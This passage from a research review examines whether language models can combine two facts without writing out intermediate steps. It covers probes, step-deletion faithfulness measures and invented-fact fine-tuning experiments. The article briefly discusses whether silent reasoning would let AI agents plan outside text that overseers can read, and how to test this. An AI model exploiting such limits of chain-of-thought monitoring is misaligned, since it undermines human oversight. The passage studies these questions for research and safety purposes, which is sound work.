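On MMLU, however, the result was reversed. With Qwen3-8B, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final-answer probe could already predict the answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, this probe usually predicted the wrong choice it would make, so the probe was not just detecting which option was correct.

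These results support Boppana and colleagues' observation that answers to recall questions are readable early. They weaken the inference that the model has already decided by then, because it may lean towards one option and still change to another. To show that it has decided, researchers would have to show that the early signal controls the final answer. Han and colleagues tried to push Qwen3.5-4B towards a different answer, but the intervention changed none of 400 answers, even just before the model answered. They treat this as a failure of the method and draw no conclusion from it.

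Forced answers avoid the problem of interpreting what a probe detects, but they have a similar limitation because they show what the model outputs when made to stop, which may differ from what it has settled on. Someone asked to guess halfway through a calculation may guess correctly and still need the rest of it to be sure.

### Deleting one step at a time

Researchers can test commercial models without access to their activations by deleting steps and asking for the answer again. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, did this with 16 models on six tasks, including film reviews, school mathematics and medical questions. None of the tasks was a multi-hop test of the kind discussed here. They defined two measures:

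necessity = share of steps whose removal changes the answer

sufficiency = share of steps that yield the same answer when shown alone

For most general-purpose models, deleting a written step changed the answer less than 18% of the time on film reviews and mathematics. The figure for GPT-5.4 on film reviews was 0.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer 74–88% of the time on five of the six tasks. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative steps, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, trains it to write steps that it uses.

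The high figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. In the film-review task, the model only has to classify a review as positive or negative, and the full review stayed in the prompt. Yet removing one sentence of reasoning supposedly changed the answer 88% of the time. Given the review and a single step, the model recovered its original answer less than 2% of the time, although random guessing would do so half the time. The scoring program may have been unable to read an answer in many responses, which would count as a change.

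Such an effect can be large. In the study, an early version of the program misread Claude Opus's answers on a news-classification task and calculated an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73%. The corrected program calculated 86% and 3.5%.

The reinforcement learning explanation is also uncertain. Basu and Chakraborty themselves cite *RFEval*, which found that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

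### Why deleting a redundant step changes nothing

The low figures are more believable, but they do not show that the written steps had no effect on the answer. A model that can answer the Imagine question directly will still say "Yoko Ono" after someone deletes the line about Lennon, even if it had used that line when it was there.

Basu and Chakraborty considered and rejected this objection. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most one of them. By their reasoning, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But if each route is sufficient on its own, disrupting one never changes the answer, so two routes, one through the text and one directly from the review, are enough to reduce necessity to zero.

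The overall share of changed answers therefore depends heavily on how many questions a model can answer directly. The table uses invented numbers for two models that each answer 100 questions correctly when they write out their steps. Both models rely on the sub-answer to the same extent for questions they cannot answer directly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer also right | 80 questions | 10 questions |
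| Answers in this group that change after deletion | 0 | 0 |
| Direct answer wrong | 20 questions | 90 questions |
| Answers in this group that change after deletion | 18 | 81 |
| **Share changed, all questions** | **18%** | **81%** |
| **Share changed, direct answer wrong** | **90%** | **90%** |

Splitting the questions by whether the direct answer was right removes the difference between Model A and Model B. Without that split, Model A's steps appear to have little effect on its answers, while Model B's appear essential. The zeros in the second row don't show whether either model used its steps on those questions.

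Real comparisons show signs of the same effect. In Somov and colleagues' study, the models often failed to follow altered sub-answers on fact-checking, a task they could do without the sub-answers. Du and colleagues found that almost every response to hard mathematics problems had at least one influential step, while fewer responses to easy problems did. Scalena and colleagues made the split for individual questions by discarding responses whose direct answer was right. In the remaining responses, the text before the boundary mattered a great deal.

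A step can also be redundant because another line repeats its content. If a model writes "The performer is John Lennon" and then "John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono", deleting the first line leaves both the bridge entity, John Lennon, and the final answer, Yoko Ono, in the text. A fair deletion test must remove the bridge entity everywhere it appears, along with any later line that depends on it, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did when they deleted everything after the altered name.

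When the model can answer directly, replacing a name in its written steps is more informative than deleting it, because using the steps and answering directly then lead to different answers. If the model outputs "Iman", it must have used the altered line. If it outputs "Yoko Ono", its answers may generally not depend on its written steps, or it may not have used this one because it was false.

Greenblatt's questions avoid much of this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 got over 95% of the two-hop questions right with written reasoning and at most about 31% without it, so it got at least 64% of them right only when it could write. Direct answering cannot explain those successes, and the small gains from filler suggest that extra positions explain few of them. Changing the written bridge entity on those questions would show how often the answer depends on the name itself.

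## Whether models can combine facts they have never seen together

Greenblatt's questions make memorised answers unlikely, but they use real facts, and only a model's developers know what its training text contained. Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing facts, teaching them to a model separately, and asking questions that need two of them. Because they control what the model sees, they can also find out what kind of training it needs to combine facts.

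### Two invented facts

The experiment with Russ, Hay and the city of Showing comes from *The Two-Hop Curse* by Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024). They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth, and taught the models every fact. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once directly, to train the models to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

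Each question appeared in 30 wordings, so that the models would learn the fact rather than one sentence. A practice chain supplied four kinds of example and a test chain two, which gives

30 × (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) = 68,580 training examples

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their steps. When they had to answer directly, none did better than chance.

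Accuracy doesn't show partial success, since a model that answers wrongly might still rank the right city second. For the two open models, the researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the right answer a higher probability, and compared it with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. The two losses were almost identical throughout training, so the models did not favor the right city even slightly.

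### Two repairs that failed

The models failed on nearly all of the questions, while facts stored in the wrong order of layers could explain failure on only about half. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 layers of Llama 3 8B and the birthplaces into the next 12. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop practice questions, and went through the whole sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

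They also tried to make the network identify the bridge entity as it read the question, by adding a term to the training objective:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss is high when the activations at the end of "Russ's spouse", after layer 10, do not represent Hay. In one version, the logit lens had to produce the name from these activations. In another, the activations had to resemble the numbers the network uses for "Hay" when it reads the word. Training reduced the bridge loss to zero on the training questions, but this did not carry over to new ones. The model seems to have memorized the name for each training question without learning how to find it.

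The researchers suspect that models represent a name differently as an output than as an input. A model that learns whom Russ married learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it starts from "Hay" as an input. Nothing in this training requires the two representations to match. Writing the name avoids the problem because the output then becomes the next input.

### Easier conditions

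Llama 3 8B could answer some new two-hop questions directly when both facts about a couple had appeared in the same training document. It could also answer some when it had not been trained on the facts but the prompt listed them among facts about ten other couples.

The same-document result may not involve combining facts because, as the researchers point out, a document that mentions both Russ and Showing lets the model link them directly. They also tried documents that listed several marriages and then the birthplaces. Accuracy was lower but still above chance with three other couples in the document, and it fell to chance with ten, although the loss remained slightly better than chance. Even the result with three other couples is ambiguous, because a model that linked Russ to all four cities in his document could pick the right one 25% of the time without using Hay.

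In 2025, Balesni and colleagues revised the paper and added a stronger positive result, from an experiment that joined one invented fact to one real fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala, so they could ask who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly, although the training included no such questions.

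Some of that 20% is guessing. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeats the test and finds that Llama 3 8B got 8% right before training, when it could only guess about the invented people, and 17% after ordinary training. Qwen2.5 7B hardly improved, from 9% to 11%. Balesni and colleagues accounted for guessing in their loss measurements by shuffling answers within the same set, and Llama's loss was well below that baseline. These results are good evidence that Llama combined some of these facts, but much weaker evidence that models in general can do so after ordinary training.

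### How the conclusion changed

The 2024 version concluded that language models "lack a general capability" for silent two-hop reasoning. It compared this failure with the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and suggested that both might reflect a basic limit of the architecture. It also concluded that the failure could be good for safety, since AI agents that cannot reason silently would have to plan in text that people can read.

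The 2025 revision says that models are "undeniably capable" of silent two-hop reasoning and drops "curse" from the title. The result for two invented facts did not change, but the researchers now say it may be a product of an artificial set-up and warn that success on real facts could be equally misleading. They also suggest that testing whether agents can complete harmful tasks without written reasoning might be more informative for safety than asking trivia questions.

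The revision does not explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one. If facts learned by fine-tuning are too poorly represented to combine, this should fail too. Experiments on networks trained from scratch suggest an explanation.

### Practice with the second fact

In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on single facts about invented symbols and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. The networks first memorised the practice questions. They began to answer new ones only after much longer training, a delay known as grokking. The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-hop questions to single facts. The networks never learned to combine facts that had not appeared in any practice question.

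Zhang and colleagues used the same design to find out which of the two facts causes the failure. Their data contained 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts. They set aside 5% of these as isolated facts, which the network learned only on their own. The other 95% were practised facts, which could also appear in two-hop training questions. Testing every combination of practised and isolated facts gave four groups of new questions:

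| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary 8-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Reaches 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Improves later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Stays near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Stays near chance |

This pattern also fits Balesni and colleagues' results. In their test chains, both facts were isolated, because Hay's birthplace never appeared in a practice question. When they joined an invented fact to a real one, only the invented fact was certain to be isolated. The model may have used the fact about Scala's creator as a second hop many times while learning from ordinary text. Nobody has checked whether it did, but this would explain why the model could combine invented facts with real ones but not with each other.

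The explanation also predicts that models will not combine a real first fact with a newly taught second fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* provides only weak evidence against this. After ordinary training on one changed fact, models correctly answered 81–89% of two-hop questions whose final answer was the new fact. But after that training, Qwen2.5 7B kept only 42% of its correct answers to similar questions about other subjects, so it may have learned to give the new answer too readily. A model that did so would score well on the two-hop questions even without combining the facts.

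### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens and other methods to see why models fail when the second hop is an isolated fact. In their network, the bridge entity became readable by layer 5, and the layers above then had to look up the second fact.

Training on single facts does not teach the upper layers to look facts up. When the network answers a question about Hay's birthplace alone, it has found the city by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into a word. A simple linear formula could predict almost exactly how the upper layers changed the activations for single facts, but it was less accurate for two-hop questions. The upper layers can therefore look up only facts that appeared as second hops in training, although the lower layers can look up every fact.

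To test this explanation, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, using internal representations of the entity and relation as input instead of words. This training included no new two-hop questions, but the network's accuracy on the two failing groups rose substantially.

The first hop also improved with training. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's representation of a bridge entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. This usually spoiled the answer early in training but usually did not later on, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the time this changed. The network had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

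*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much networks of different sizes can store. The results suggest that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out its steps. This makes sense if the lower and upper layers each need their own copy, because the network processes a written name from the lowest layer up and can use the lower copy again. Very small networks could also get stuck memorising the answer to each two-hop question, even when combining the facts would have worked better.

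### Running the same layers twice

If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one remedy is to have them share weights. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers of their network the same weights as the bottom four. This makes it a looped network, which uses the same block of layers twice, so it can look up any fact on the second pass that it could look up on the first.

The table shows accuracy for two looped designs. One learned invented symbols, and the other learned sentences built from real Wikidata facts.

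| First fact | Second fact | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated | Practised | 97% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | 97% | 74% |
| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 62% |

The network still has to be able to use its own intermediate result as an input. In the ordinary network, the layer 5 representation of the bridge entity did not resemble the layer 1 representation produced from the entity's name (their similarity was −0.003, where 1 means identical direction). In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81.

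These networks are small and loop only once, and the gain was sometimes smaller. A Llama-style network trained on symbols reached only 54% when both facts were isolated. Still, the experiment shows that looping can remove this obstacle, which is a reason to take seriously Subramani's guess that GPT-6 Astra improved because of a loop.

### Making the bridge entity usable

Two other methods address the mismatch between a name as output and as input without changing the architecture. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* adds training examples in which the model repeats the bridge entity, such as "Hay → Hay". Small networks that had failed without these examples answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when the data contained one kind of first-hop relation, but accuracy fell as the number of relations rose to nine. When only some bridge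 entities had these extra examples, accuracy roughly matched the share of entities that had them.

The simplest of these networks learns to associate Hay with both "Hay" and "Showing". Because it also associates Russ with Hay, training gives Russ similar associations, including a weak one with "Showing". The words in the question then determine whether the network outputs a person or a city. It can answer "Showing" without first identifying Hay as Russ's spouse, which is why the paper calls the method a shortcut.

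Using invented facts ensures that the model hasn't read the link between two entities somewhere, but training can still create a direct link between entities that never appeared together. That link depends on both facts, so the network has combined them in some sense, but it did so during training rather than while answering. Replacing the bridge entity inside the network, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the spider and the ant, would help to show whether the model combines the facts while answering or uses a link formed in training.

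The method in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* works on full-size language models. It first records the model's activations when it reads the name of a real entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Scala". During training, it pulls the activations for "Nadia's favourite programming language" towards that recording. If h is the activation for the description and e the recorded one, the extra loss is

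|h − e|² / |e|²

Balesni and colleagues had also tried to control the bridge entity, but their targets were the output word and its input embedding. The new target is the network's internal representation after it reads the name. The table compares the methods on Balesni and colleagues' test with one invented and one real fact.

| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the invented facts | 8% | 9% |
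| Ordinary training | 17% | 11% |
| Best of Balesni and colleagues' two targets | 22% | 20% |
| New target | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real entity | 67% | 66% |

The last row is the practical upper limit, since it requires only the second hop. The new method reaches well over half of that score without any two-hop training questions, which means that much of the earlier failure came from how training stored the invented fact. However, the method requires an entity for which the model already has a well-established representation. It has not been tried on chains like Russ, Hay and Showing, where the model would have no such representation of Hay to copy.

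### How much practice longer chains need

The small networks needed a lot of training even for two-hop questions. In Zhang and colleagues' data there are 2,000 × 20 × 20 = 800,000 possible two-hop questions, and the network trained on 273,600 of them, about a third. Each fact used in these training questions was the second hop in about seven of them on average.

With three hops, the same facts would give 16 million possible questions, which fits the exponential growth in required training data that Yao and colleagues found. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain that many examples of long chains, since people rarely write a four-hop description when they could use a name.

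### The birth-year test

The models discussed so far had to recall facts from their weights. In the latest part of *Physics of Language Models*, a manuscript released in November 2026, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu put the facts in the prompt so that the models didn't have to recall them. He trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others used alternatives to attention that require less computation.

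The test gives the birth years of three people and then introduces three more, each born in the same year as someone in the first group. For example, Ann was born in 1987, Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model has to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Ann is the bridge entity. A guess among the three years is right 33% of the time.

Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and the rest stayed within five percentage points of guessing. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, then

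s + (1 − s) / 3 = 0.5, so s = 0.25

On that assumption, even the best models solved only about a quarter of the questions. The models could easily find the facts, since all of them correctly answered at least 99% of questions about a year that the prompt stated directly. Changing the wording or replacing birth years with cities or colleges did not help.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess when the prompt contains distracting statements as well as the two they need. They trained a three-layer transformer on a similar task. It also guessed at first, but then its accuracy rose abruptly to 100%. A model that scores near chance may therefore still be able to learn the skill with more training.

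Other results support this reading. When Greenblatt supplied the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 did three lookups in a row without error, a harder task than the birth-year test. Allen-Zhu expects larger models to learn the skill and reports that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn multi-hop retrieval from data designed to teach it. He recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training. His results suggest that ordinary web text teaches this skill slowly, but they do not show a limit on what transformers can learn.

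### Written steps on unfamiliar problems

If models need practice to combine facts silently, they might also need it to combine facts in written steps. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this with small transformers trained from scratch on strings of letters. The networks learned to shift every letter along the alphabet and to rotate the letters' positions, writing out the string after each operation. For example, shifting each letter of CATS by one place gives DBUT, and moving the first letter to the end then gives BUTD.

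The networks were perfect on the combinations of operations they had trained on. On unfamiliar combinations, almost none of their solutions were fully correct, even when they had trained on each operation in other combinations. Accuracy also dropped when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training. Some networks wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. Others reached the right answer through wrong steps, which is possible because the two operations give the same result in either order.

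A little further training on the unfamiliar problems restored much of the lost performance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written steps reproduce patterns from the training data and do not reflect a general ability to reason. This fairly describes their networks, but those networks had never seen any other kind of text, so they had no chance to learn a procedure that works across many problems.

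When Balesni and colleagues left the examples with written steps out of the training data, Llama 3 8B did much worse at answering with written steps, although it still knew the individual facts. With those examples, it could apply the procedure to chains of facts it had never practised. Training on examples of direct answers did not let it answer unpractised chains directly. The model needs practice to answer either way, but practising the procedure is enough for written steps, while answering directly also seems to need practice with the particular facts.

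### Whether small experiments represent frontier models

A failure in these experiments may be weak evidence about leading models, which are trained on trillions of words and under different conditions. In Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, the model went through the training data only once. Hay appeared in only two single facts, while a real person or country appears in many thousands of sentences and in many roles. The network that Zhang and colleagues analysed in most detail was trained only on symbols.

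The objection is right that models can combine facts without writing out their steps. With filler in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of Greenblatt's two-hop questions, which combined facts it had probably never seen together. Changing how training stores a fact also produced a large gain, which is evidence against a fixed limit.

But Greenblatt's questions do not test the narrower finding that a model cannot use a fact as a second hop if it has only seen that fact on its own. The pairing of Tesla's age at death with the name of element 86 is new, but the element's name could have served as a second hop in many other contexts, such as puzzles and textbook exercises. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary network would also succeed on such a question. To test the finding on a frontier model, a developer would have to add invented facts to the model's main training data and control which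 ones ever appear as a second hop. No developer has published such a test.

Size alone does not seem to remove the problem either. GPT-4o failed as completely as Llama 3 8B at combining two invented facts. In tests where the new fact supplied the bridge entity, Qwen2.5 7B reached 30% accuracy after ordinary training, and the version with twice as many parameters reached 38%.

The objection is weakest for facts added to a model after its main training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records is doing roughly what Balesni and colleagues did when they fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service. Such a model may correctly answer which manager runs a project and which office each manager works in, yet be unable to answer where the project's manager works unless it first writes out the manager's name.
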